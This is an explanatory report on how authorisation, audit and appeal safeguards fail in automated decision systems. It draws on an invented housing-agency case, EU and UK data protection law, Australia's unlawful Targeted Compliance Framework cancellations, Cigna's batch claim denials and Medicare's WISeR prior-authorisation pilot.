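# How authorisation, audit and appeal fail in deployed AI decision systems, and how to document the failures

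## What authorisation, audit and appeal do in an AI decision system

An AI decision system is software whose output decides, or strongly influences, what happens to a person or what action an organisation takes. Welfare agencies use such systems to stop benefits, health insurers to refuse cover, employers to screen applicants, and ride-hailing companies to suspend drivers' accounts. The operator is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. Another company, the vendor, has often built the system.

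Some of this software learned its rules from past data (machine learning), and some follows a few rules that a programmer typed in, but the letter looks the same to a person who loses a benefit. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) uses "automated decision-making" for both kinds, including a computerised decision tree that leads an official through a case in stages. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, doubts that a short set of if-then rules is AI, but accepts that the resulting decisions can still be automated decisions in law. It also expects a human reviewer to find a mistake in such rules fairly easily, but to have more trouble finding one in a machine-learning model.

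Three safeguards should keep decisions made with AI answerable. Authorisation is the legal power, delegation or permission under which someone takes a decision. Audit is an examination, by the operator or an outsider, of a system or its decisions against a stated standard. It depends on an audit trail, the stored records from which a person can later reconstruct a particular decision. Appeal is any route by which the affected person can have the decision reconsidered, from an internal review to a court.

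### One decision, from rule to review

In an invented case, a city agency pays a housing allowance to 40,000 households. The law lets the agency suspend payment if an officer has reasonable grounds to believe that a household is hiding income and the household has had fourteen days to answer. Ms Adler works part-time, reports her wages and receives the allowance.

The agency hires a vendor to find hidden income. Somebody must then turn the law into a specification, the written instructions a programmer follows, but nobody can program "reasonable grounds to believe" as it stands. The specification therefore requires a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a household is to have unreported earnings, and automatic suspension at 80 or above. It omits the officer and the fourteen days. Authorisation acts at this point, before the software has read any files, and a lawyer who compared the specification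 with the law would probably see the gap in an afternoon. In English administrative law, as Sales sets it out, a public decision-maker must stay within its powers and must neither delegate its discretion nor fetter it by binding itself in advance where the law requires judgement. A cut-off that suspends people automatically is open to challenge on each of those grounds.

The system then reads payroll data. One record lists Ms Adler as holding a full-time job that belongs to another woman with the same name and date of birth. The model gives her a score of 86, which is above the threshold of 80, so her allowance stops on the first of the month.

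At a threshold of 80 the software suspends 600 households that month, and at 70 it would suspend 1,500. Whoever picks the threshold decides how many honest tenants lose their rent money for each concealment the agency catches. Nothing in the model determines what that ratio should be, so the threshold, like the specification, needs approval from someone with the power to make policy, even though it can look like a technical setting.

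Auditors mainly examine the middle of the path. They can test whether payroll records reach the right people, how many households scoring above 80 had hidden income, and whether mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. To check Ms Adler's case, an auditor needs to know which record the system read, which version of the model scored it and what the threshold was that day. Sales lists a good audit trail among the possible advantages of automation, because officials can use it to give the citizen reasons, but a system leaves one only if programmers choose to build it that way.

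Ms Adler then receives a notice. If it names the employer and the dates, she can quickly see that she never worked there, but if it mentions only "a change in your circumstances", she can't tell what to dispute. The notice is therefore part of the appeal, which continues when she asks for a review and an officer opens her file. The ICO wants that officer to have the authority and capability to change the decision, and to look at all the relevant data, including anything she supplies.

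If the officer restores her payment, that settles only her case. The same fault in the payroll matching may have affected others among the 600, most of whom will not appeal. Finding them requires someone to take the result of her appeal back to the audit.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press article, describes a chain in which a model produces a score from data and a threshold turns that score into an outcome. This describes the software fairly, but much of what can go wrong for Ms Adler happens outside it, in the specification someone wrote beforehand and in the letter and review that follow.

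### Five ways a safeguard can fail

A safeguard failure occurs when an authorisation, audit or appeal arrangement is absent, is bypassed, exists in name only, is aimed at the wrong thing, or has no effect on the outcome. These five categories are this report's working classification, and none of the laws described below uses it. A single case will often fit two categories.

| Form | Meaning | Example from the invented agency |
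|---|---|---|
| Absent | The safeguard does not exist. | Households have no way to contest a suspension. |
| Bypassed | The safeguard exists, and the operator or its software goes round it. | The law gives households fourteen days to answer; the software suspends them at once. |
| Nominal | Someone performs the step without the time, information or power to change the outcome. | One officer approves 600 suspensions in four hours, at 24 seconds each, and sees only names and scores. |
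| Aimed at the wrong thing | The safeguard works, but on a question other than the one that matters. | An auditor confirms that the payroll data is secure, and nobody asks whether it belongs to the right people. |
| Without effect | The safeguard finds the fault, and the outcome stands. | An auditor reports the mismatched records in March, and the agency is still suspending people on them in June. |

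The labels matter because each failure needs a different repair. An agency with no appeal route has to create one. An agency whose officer approves a case every 24 seconds gains nothing by adding a second officer who works at the same speed. An audit that had no effect still leaves a written warning, and anyone who later asks what the agency knew, and when, will start with it. Nominal review is probably the hardest failure to prove from outside, because a 24-second approval and an hour-long one can leave identical records.

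### Wrong decisions and failed safeguards

A wrong decision and a failed safeguard are different things, and either can occur without the other.

Mr Brandt, another tenant of the invented city, did hide a job. The software gave him a score of 91 and stopped his allowance the same night, without an officer reading his file or a fourteen-day wait. It was right about the facts, but the agency had no power to stop the allowance that way. In a changed version of Ms Adler's case, an officer reads her file, writes to her about the payroll record and waits fourteen days. She is in hospital and does not answer. The officer suspends the allowance on what looks like good evidence. Ms Adler appeals when she comes home, and a week later the agency pays her in full. The suspension is a mistake, but the officer has the power to order it, and the appeal corrects it.

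Courts that supervise public bodies make much the same separation. In judicial review, Sales explains, an English court asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision-maker kept within its legal power, and whether the result fell outside the range of reasonable responses, but it typically does not judge the merits of the decision. Mr Brandt could win such a case even though he hid the job, while Ms Adler, in the hospital version, would probably lose.

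The ICO warns that even a highly accurate machine-learning system will occasionally reach the wrong decision about an individual. One cause it gives is outliers, people whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data. Another is a design choice that nobody questions until someone complains, such as grouping ages 20 to 39 together when narrower bands might have produced quite different predictions. A known error rate is a reason to have an appeal route, but it does not prove that the route failed.

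However, if 200 of the 600 suspensions were wrong and an auditor had just passed the system, the error count would be strong evidence that the audit had failed. An operator that answers every complaint with "no system is perfect" has stopped checking how often its system is wrong.

### The legal minimum in Europe, Britain and the United States

Rijo traces the idea that a machine alone should not judge a person to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. The European Union generalised the rule in 1995 and carried it into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

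Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person, such as the refusal of a social benefit, or an effect of similar weight, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Ms Adler's suspension meets all three. The agency may go ahead only if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she gave explicit consent. If the agency relies on contract or consent, she has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must itself contain suitable protections. Stricter conditions apply to data on health, ethnicity and other special categories. Other articles of the GDPR also require the agency to explain the logic of the decision.

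Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its reach depends on how that word is read. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that "a token review" by a human does not take a decision outside the article. They also read the article as a prohibition, which binds the operator whether or not anyone invokes it. The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's reach in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, under which a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under ICO guidance that predates the recent change in British law, a person must step in on request when the system decides alone. An operator that claims its system does not decide alone must meet the far more demanding requirement of having a person meaningfully involved in every decision.

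Britain has since left this model. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging that must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Operators may take significant decisions this way without first finding an exception, so long as they give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If the decision uses special-category data, the operator still needs explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions"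 to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the new articles are not retroactive, so a decision made in January 2026 still falls under the old rule.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that treat human involvement in a described class of cases as meaningful. This would take the whole class outside the four safeguards. The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the result, which even the officer with 24 seconds per case has.

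None of this gives Ms Adler's agency the power to suspend her. An operator can comply fully with data protection law and still lack authority under the benefit law.

In the United States, constitutional law is the starting point for appeals over public benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments. Recipients got seven days' notice with reasons and a review on paper, but a full hearing only after payments had stopped. The Court found no constitutional fault in the notice, but it struck down the procedure because recipients could not appear before the official who decided, present evidence orally or question the witnesses against them. The majority reasoned that a person without other means who loses welfare has nothing to live on while she waits, and that the search for food and rent makes her less able to fight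 the decision. State rules required the later hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but counsel conceded in argument that officials did not keep to those limits.

The state must give notice that details the reasons, and hold a hearing before the payments end. The person who decides must be impartial, must not have taken part in the determination under review, and should state the reasons and the evidence relied on. The city had objected that stopping payments quickly protects public money and that most people accept a termination without challenge. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe and could rarely recover. The majority accepted that cost. It also recognised that some other government benefits may end without a prior hearing, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court declined to require one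 for disability benefits. These protections bind governments, and a private insurer or employer must provide them only where another law requires it.

### When the EU AI Act's duties begin

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets further duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but most of those duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* summarises as including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. It moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation (Annex I). Legislators postponed these sections mainly because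 technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late.

Most systems that decide about benefits, jobs and credit belong to the Annex III group, so the Act does not require their operators and vendors to build in automatic logging (Article 12) or effective human oversight (Article 14) until December 2027. Until then, operators also do not have to assign competent people to that oversight or keep the logs (Article 26), and public bodies do not have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it (Article 27). Someone who documents a failure in 2026 can cite these articles as upcoming requirements, but not as rules that the operator broke.

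The duty to report serious incidents (Article 73) and the individual's right to an explanation (Article 86) are outside the postponed sections, so they take effect on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But both apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so it is doubtful that either can bind anyone before December 2027. The European Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote.

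If an operator put a system into service before the relevant start date, the EU's AI Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully marketed before that date, later units of the same type and model get the same treatment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline even if their design does not change, and for Ms Adler's agency that would be 2 August 2030.

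## Decisions the law did not authorise

A legislature usually gives a power to an office-holder, and there are several steps between that grant and a computer's decision. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 gives the power to cut a job seeker's benefit to the Secretary, the official who heads the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). The Secretary delegates it to officers of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Somebody then writes business rules, the operating instructions for staff and software (such as "after a third failure without an excuse, cancel"), and programmers turn those rules into code. Section 6A of the Act also lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which count as the Secretary's own.

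Each handover can go wrong. Officials can misread a delegation. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), a tax officer had legal authority to waive about $335,000 of interest but believed that anything over $75,000 needed a more senior colleague. Business rules can leave out something the statute requires, as the invented housing agency's specification left out the officer and the fourteen days.

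Code can also depart from the business rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees Australia's federal agencies, lists several such errors in the investigation report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). DEWR's IT staff found one in April 2020. That error and a second one kept 1,165 people in a penalty phase for too long. DEWR did not release fixes until August and September 2023, and those fixes caused a third error, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people.

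Finally, the statute can change while the rules and software meant to implement it stay the same. The housing agency's specification was wrong from the start, whereas the Australian rule on cancelling benefits matched the statute on this point when the software went live in 2018 and stopped matching it on 8 April 2022.

### From "must" to "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), run largely by software, penalises Australian job seekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job searches. Contracted job agencies, called providers, set most of the tasks and record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia interviews the person, and if it finds her capable of the tasks, she enters the Penalty Zone. There, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment and a second costs two. A third cancels her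 payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

The TCF software follows programmed rules and does not learn from data. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) counts both rule-based and machine-learning systems as automation in Australian government. The case belongs here because the fault lay between the statute and the software, and a machine-learning system would be just as vulnerable to the same fault. The missing step is also easy to see when the rules are fixed.

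The step is in section 42AF(2) of the Act, which governs that third failure. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed one verb.

| Step | Law before the amendment | Law after the amendment | What happened in practice, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the person persistently failed to meet her obligations? | Required | Required | The system counted her failures |
| 2. Does she have a reasonable excuse? | Required | Required | A Services Australia officer decided |
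| 3. Should she lose the payment? | No choice: "the Secretary must" impose a penalty | A choice: "the Secretary may" impose one | Nobody considered it; the system cancelled the payment once the officer recorded the failure |

The government's explanatory memorandum said the discretion was for cases where a penalty would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". Its example was someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day. An officer might find that this person had no good excuse for missing the appointment and still think four weeks without income was too much. After April 2022 the law required the officer to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, but the software had no step for this.

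The Secretary paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. By then the system had made 985 of them, affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). After the pause, the system automatically and wrongly cancelled the payments of another 45 people. It did so under a different provision, section 42AM, which covers people who do not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. The Secretary did not pause cancellations under that section until 24 September. DEWR staff briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024, and the Secretary told the Ombudsman about the problem on 4 December.

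An officer ruled on the excuse in all 985 decisions, so anyone who asked whether a person checked each case before the payment stopped would truthfully have been told yes. But the officer answered only the question in step 2 and did not consider the other question Parliament had added.

### How two agencies missed one word

The first of the Ombudsman's five findings is that the cancellations were unlawful. The software constrained the officers' discretion, and in any case they did not exercise it.

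DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment's new wording to reflect existing practice, so it planned no change to procedures or software. Its policy team knew that the system cancelled payments automatically and assumed the department's lawyers knew too. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what "may" implied, and later said the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

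Services Australia came closest to catching the problem. On 23 April 2021 its staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that it understood the change would not affect Services Australia, and that the agencies could reassess if an effect emerged. The government introduced the bill on 27 May. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had satisfied itself that the change would not affect it. He judged the consultation insufficient, both within DEWR and between the agencies, but acknowledged that the change was a small part of a large bill they were preparing quickly.

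The Ombudsman found that neither agency's quality checks picked up the error. DEWR tested each software release against the business rules, but those rules were out of date, so code could pass the test without complying with the statute. DEWR's other reviews mostly looked at whether individual decisions were sound. Services Australia had a tool for identifying decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff assumed automatic cancellation was lawful, so the tool was unlikely to flag those cancellations.

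The Ombudsman's guide to automated decision-making tells agencies to test a system against the legislation itself, repeat the test whenever they modify the system, and keep monitoring its decisions. Nobody modified the system in April 2022. An agency that tests only when it releases new software has nothing to prompt a test when Parliament changes the law.

The 2022 Act also required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy, accessibility and freedom from bias in employment services, but the Secretary never did. DEWR drafted one and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023, then deferred the work after the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare-debt scheme. It wanted the framework to be consistent with a government-wide approach that the Attorney-General's Department was developing.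 The Ombudsman understood this concern but pointed out that the Secretary could have made the instrument and revised it later. He found that a delay of more than three years did not satisfy the Act.

The Ombudsman's remaining finding is about the ten months between the first warning and the pause. External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The final advice came in September. The Ombudsman did not decide whether DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, but he thought it knew enough to act by March. It appeared to him that DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers rather than carry it itself.

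DEWR did not announce the pause at the time. It wrote in a note to statistics published that November that the problem had appeared in July 2024 and that it had "immediately stopped" the cancellations. A researcher who relied on that note would not learn of the ten months.

### What the agencies did for the 964

DEWR began writing to the affected people in June 2025. It chose to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. This has some justification, because compensation has to reflect what each person lost, and someone whose payment would have stopped anyway may have lost nothing. But nobody had considered whether cancellation was appropriate when the payments were cancelled, so the files are unlikely to hold much evidence on that question. DEWR was also judging, after the event, the outcome of a decision it had failed to provide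 for.

In his second report the Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. He reasoned that every payment had stopped unlawfully, whatever a lawful decision might have been. He objected most to the burden of proof, because people whom DEWR's reviewers turned down had to supply information about events up to three years old, after a mistake they had not made. Some were badly placed to do so, as 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service.

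By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each on average. That is close to four weeks of JobSeeker Payment at the lowest rate the Ombudsman quotes, so it cannot have covered much beyond the missing benefit. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. DEWR did not tell people in its first letter when or why their payment had stopped. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still warning people that they might lose their payment after their next failure.

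DEWR accepted every recommendation in the first report, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. DEWR also conceded, and a Deloitte review of the system agreed, that neither the 2018 launch nor the 2022 changes had properly translated the legislation into decisions and software. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the second set of recommendations "as they pertain to the department". Eight days later, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced money for compensation and for safeguards on discretion. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) put the total at $44 million, most of it for human decision-makers.

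By mid-2026 the software was offline for an upgrade expected to last several months, as Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*. In August, DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) set out a staged return, with each power to resume only once the Secretary was satisfied that decisions and software would comply with the law. According to DEWR, the powers to cancel payments under section 42AM and to suspend payments to people who refuse work resumed on 26 October 2026. The other powers, including cancellation under section 42AF(2), are due to resume in early 2027.

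Welfare groups that sit on DEWR's own reference group opposed the restart. In the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), they said that DEWR had left their questions unanswered, and that the cancellation rules now returning had ended more than 80,000 payments in one year before the pause. By that count, the 964 people in the Ombudsman's reports were affected by one of the scheme's less-used powers. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) adds that the resumed cancellations can happen without human oversight. Such cancellations could still be lawful if section 42AM requires no judgement. If it does require judgement, DEWR should be able to name the officer who exercises it.

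### Whether an automated output is a decision at all

The cancellations were unlawful decisions only if they were decisions. Under Australian law they may not have been, because of a tax case that involved only a template letter.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including $335,000 of interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The officer in charge, Mr Celantano, meant to put off that decision and give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself. Celantano entered some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter it produced. In that letter, dated 8 December 2014, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it described as including estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid by the deadline. The office later agreed to waive only a small part of the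 interest.

All three judges in *Pintarich* agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. Two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still held that the office had made no decision to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had sent the letter but had reached no conclusion about the interest. The two judges accepted that people might think this unfair, but believed that such a mismatch between act and conclusion was unlikely to arise very often.

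Justice Kerr dissented. He would have judged the matter objectively, by asking whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter by saying that its computer had printed something its officer did not intend. He doubted that such mismatches would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work, and wrote that the usual account of a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He also noted that the bank had lent money in reliance on the letter, which the majority treated as deciding nothing about the interest.

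Kerr seems to be right about frequency, since agencies now routinely send template letters. But Pintarich failed to get the case before the High Court, as Legalwise Seminars reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, so the majority's ruling stands. It is unclear how far the ruling extends, because the majority offered its account as a general statement that might not suit every issue, and the dispute was about whether the office had already used its power to waive interest. *Deliberation and automation* addresses the separate question of whether a citizen can take an automated refusal to court, and argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision" in the main federal statute on judicial review.

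In a TCF cancellation, an officer concluded that the job seeker had no reasonable excuse, but nobody concluded that she should lose her payment. Under the majority's test, the cancellation was therefore an outward act without a decision. That could help her, because her payment may never have lawfully stopped, but it could also leave her with nothing to appeal against.

Section 6A of the social security Act avoids the puzzle by treating the computer's decision as the Secretary's. Kerr mentions a similar clause in the Business Names Registration Act 2011. Such a clause settles whose decision it is but does not supply the judgement that "may" requires. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful even though section 6A was in force. It is still unclear whether software could ever supply that judgement. According to the Ombudsman's guide, the courts have not made clear whether a person must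 exercise every discretion personally, and agencies should not automate a discretion without independent legal advice.

Since *Pintarich*, Parliament's main response for job seekers has been to require a Digital Protections Framework. DEWR had still not met that requirement when the Ombudsman reported. The Attorney-General's Department has also published a consultation paper on reforming the legislation that governs automated decisions across government.

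### Two remedies, tried on this case

The Ombudsman recommended annual training in administrative law and a "placemat" for staff that sets out who is responsible for what when agencies draft legislation. Both may help, but they rely on a busy official remembering to ask the right question. Two stricter measures would build the question into the process.

An agency can trace each coded rule to its legal source by keeping a register of every automated step that can take something away from a person. Each entry records the section the step rests on, the wording at the time, and who exercises each power in that section. In 2018 the entry for automatic cancellation would have cited section 42AF(2) and the word "must", and it would have been correct. In April 2021, when Services Australia asked about the removal of "must", anyone could have looked up the section in the register and found an automatic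 step that depended on that word. DEWR's lawyers would not have had to guess how the system worked.

A register helps only if someone consults it, however, and this one would have gone out of date on 8 April 2022. It also would not have revealed the errors that held 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone if, as seems likely, the business rule was right and the code was wrong. Finding errors of that kind requires testing the running software.

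The other measure is to re-authorise the system whenever the law changes. If Parliament amends a section in the register, every automated step that relies on that section loses its authorisation on the day the amendment takes effect, unless a named official has certified that the step still complies. This rule would have stopped automatic cancellation before the first of the 985 cases, unless an official had certified it.

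DEWR believed that the amendment changed nothing, so an official who shared that belief might well have signed the certificate in good faith within a minute. The certificate therefore has to name the screen on which an officer chooses whether to cancel, and give that officer's job title. The TCF had no such screen, so even an official who misunderstood the amendment could not have named one.

Re-authorisation could also have shortened the ten-month delay if serious legal doubt suspended permission as an amendment does. If the cancellations were spread evenly, about 36 people a month lost their payments while DEWR waited for advice. Stopping sooner means the government keeps paying some people whom it could lawfully have cut off, a cost the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The rule should cover only steps that penalise people, because an agency that stopped paying benefits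 every time Parliament amended the Act would harm far more than 964 people.

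## Human approval that does not decide

The Targeted Compliance Framework had no screen where an officer could choose whether to cancel a payment. Many other systems have one, and their operators rely heavily on it. For example, a company doctor signs the refusal of a medical claim, or a judge signs an arrest warrant, and the signature is supposed to turn a software output into a decision by someone with the legal power to make it.

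Human approval works only if the person who signs has reached the conclusion herself. To do that, she needs time to read the case and access to the underlying evidence, such as the medical notes or the payroll record, because she can't detect a score's mistakes from the score alone. She also needs the power to depart from the output, in practice as well as on paper. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a form and a call to a supervisor, most busy people will approve. She must also not be penalised for departing from the output. In a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that predicts how long patients will need nursing care, the plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth disciplined staff who departed from the software's predictions.

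If any one of these is missing, the review is nominal. Some American states have begun to write parts of the list into law. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, Arizona requires an insurer's clinical staff to review each refusal of prior authorisation individually, and requires the insurer's medical directors to use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland and Nebraska only forbid insurers to refuse care based solely on an algorithm, a rule that an insurer can more easily satisfy by having a person sign the refusal.

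### Cigna's batch denials

In many US states a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, signed such rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna's software, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), holds a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness, and flags claims that don't match. PxDx uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the case is relevant because the dispute is about the doctor's signature. Signing without opening the file would be no more of a review if a machine-learning model had flagged the claim.

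According to internal Cigna documents, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. If that was usual, the 1.2 seconds may not be time that anyone spent thinking about a patient.

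On this account, the doctors had neither time nor evidence. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims. It is less clear whether a doctor who slowed down would have faced consequences, although Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

Muney defended the practice on grounds of cost, saying that individual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way cost up to a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, which its staff estimated would produce 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. On those figures, ordinary review could easily have cost more than the denials saved, so they made financial sense largely because nobody had to read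 the files.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, and that the review denies nobody care because it comes after treatment. It declined to answer further questions. Muney maintained that the list picked out only claims that Cigna had a right to deny. The trade outlet Becker's reported Cigna's later, stronger response in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. A class action filed in federal court in Sacramento in July 2023 alleges that Cigna broke a California law requiring individual examination of claims, News12 reported.

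At least one such claim should have been paid. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, calling it "not medically necessary". The test had found a deficiency. Seven months after it was done, an outside reviewer read his records and ruled that it was justified. A doctor who opened the file at the start would probably have reached the same conclusion.

### Who refuses care in Medicare's WISeR pilot

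Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, rarely required approval before treatment until 2026. That January the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes. CMS had some reason to review these services. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* cites a federal inspector's warning that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

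CMS assigned each state to a technology company that uses AI to assess requests for approval. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the companies took requests from 5 January for treatment on or after 15 January. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat the patient and let the company examine the bill before Medicare pays.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires the company's clinician to conduct a medical review and "confirm" that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria before the company refuses it. The rule sets no minimum time for the review, and a clinician whose task is to confirm sees the case after someone or something else has reached a view. However, the clinician is meant to have the documents during the review, which PxDx reviewers apparently did not.

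The way the companies are paid works against her independence. A company earns nothing for an approval, but for a refusal it can earn 25% of what Medicare typically spends on that treatment in the area, after a discount for claims that Medicare used to refuse anyway and an adjustment for quality. If the treatment typically costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 10%, the refusal is worth $225 before the quality adjustment.

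CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that other terms discourage wrong refusals. It pays a company only once per patient and treatment, however often the doctor resubmits, and the company bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS withholds or takes back the money if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, and it audits the companies' decisions. These terms work well when a doctor contests a wrong refusal, but an uncontested one earns the company as much as a correct refusal unless an audit finds it. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, reports in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* that CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

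Much of what the public knows about the pilot comes from a lawsuit. In January 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS for the companies' contracts and applications, and for any audits and any tests for accuracy or bias (EFF, *FOIA Request*, 2026). EFF sued for these records on 25 March but did not ask the court to stop the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages in October.

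EFF learned from the September records that a low quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5 to 10%, so the $225 refusal would still bring in a little over $200. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Only refusals need a clinician, so it could do this without anyone reading a file.

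High refusal rates don't show whether clinicians are making the decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that doctors in Texas won approval on the first try for about 62% of requests. In its complaint, EFF compared the Texas rate with about 92% in Medicare's privately run plans. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, said in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* that he had expected a gap like this early on. Doctors who are new to the paperwork will leave things out, and a careful reviewer would refuse those requests too. Cohere Health, the Texas company, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. If that is right, its clinicians make the refusals themselves.

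CMS has acted mostly on problems it could see from outside. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months CMS sent requests for information or corrective plans to at least four of the six companies over late answers, technical failures and poor communication. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) describes the plan that CMS required from Virtix for missing a 72-hour deadline. Patients in pain need answers quickly (one request had waited 83 days), but a company can meet a deadline by giving each clinician less time per file. The minutes a clinician spends on a refusal and how often she disagrees with the software would be more informative, but EFF reported neither figure in September.

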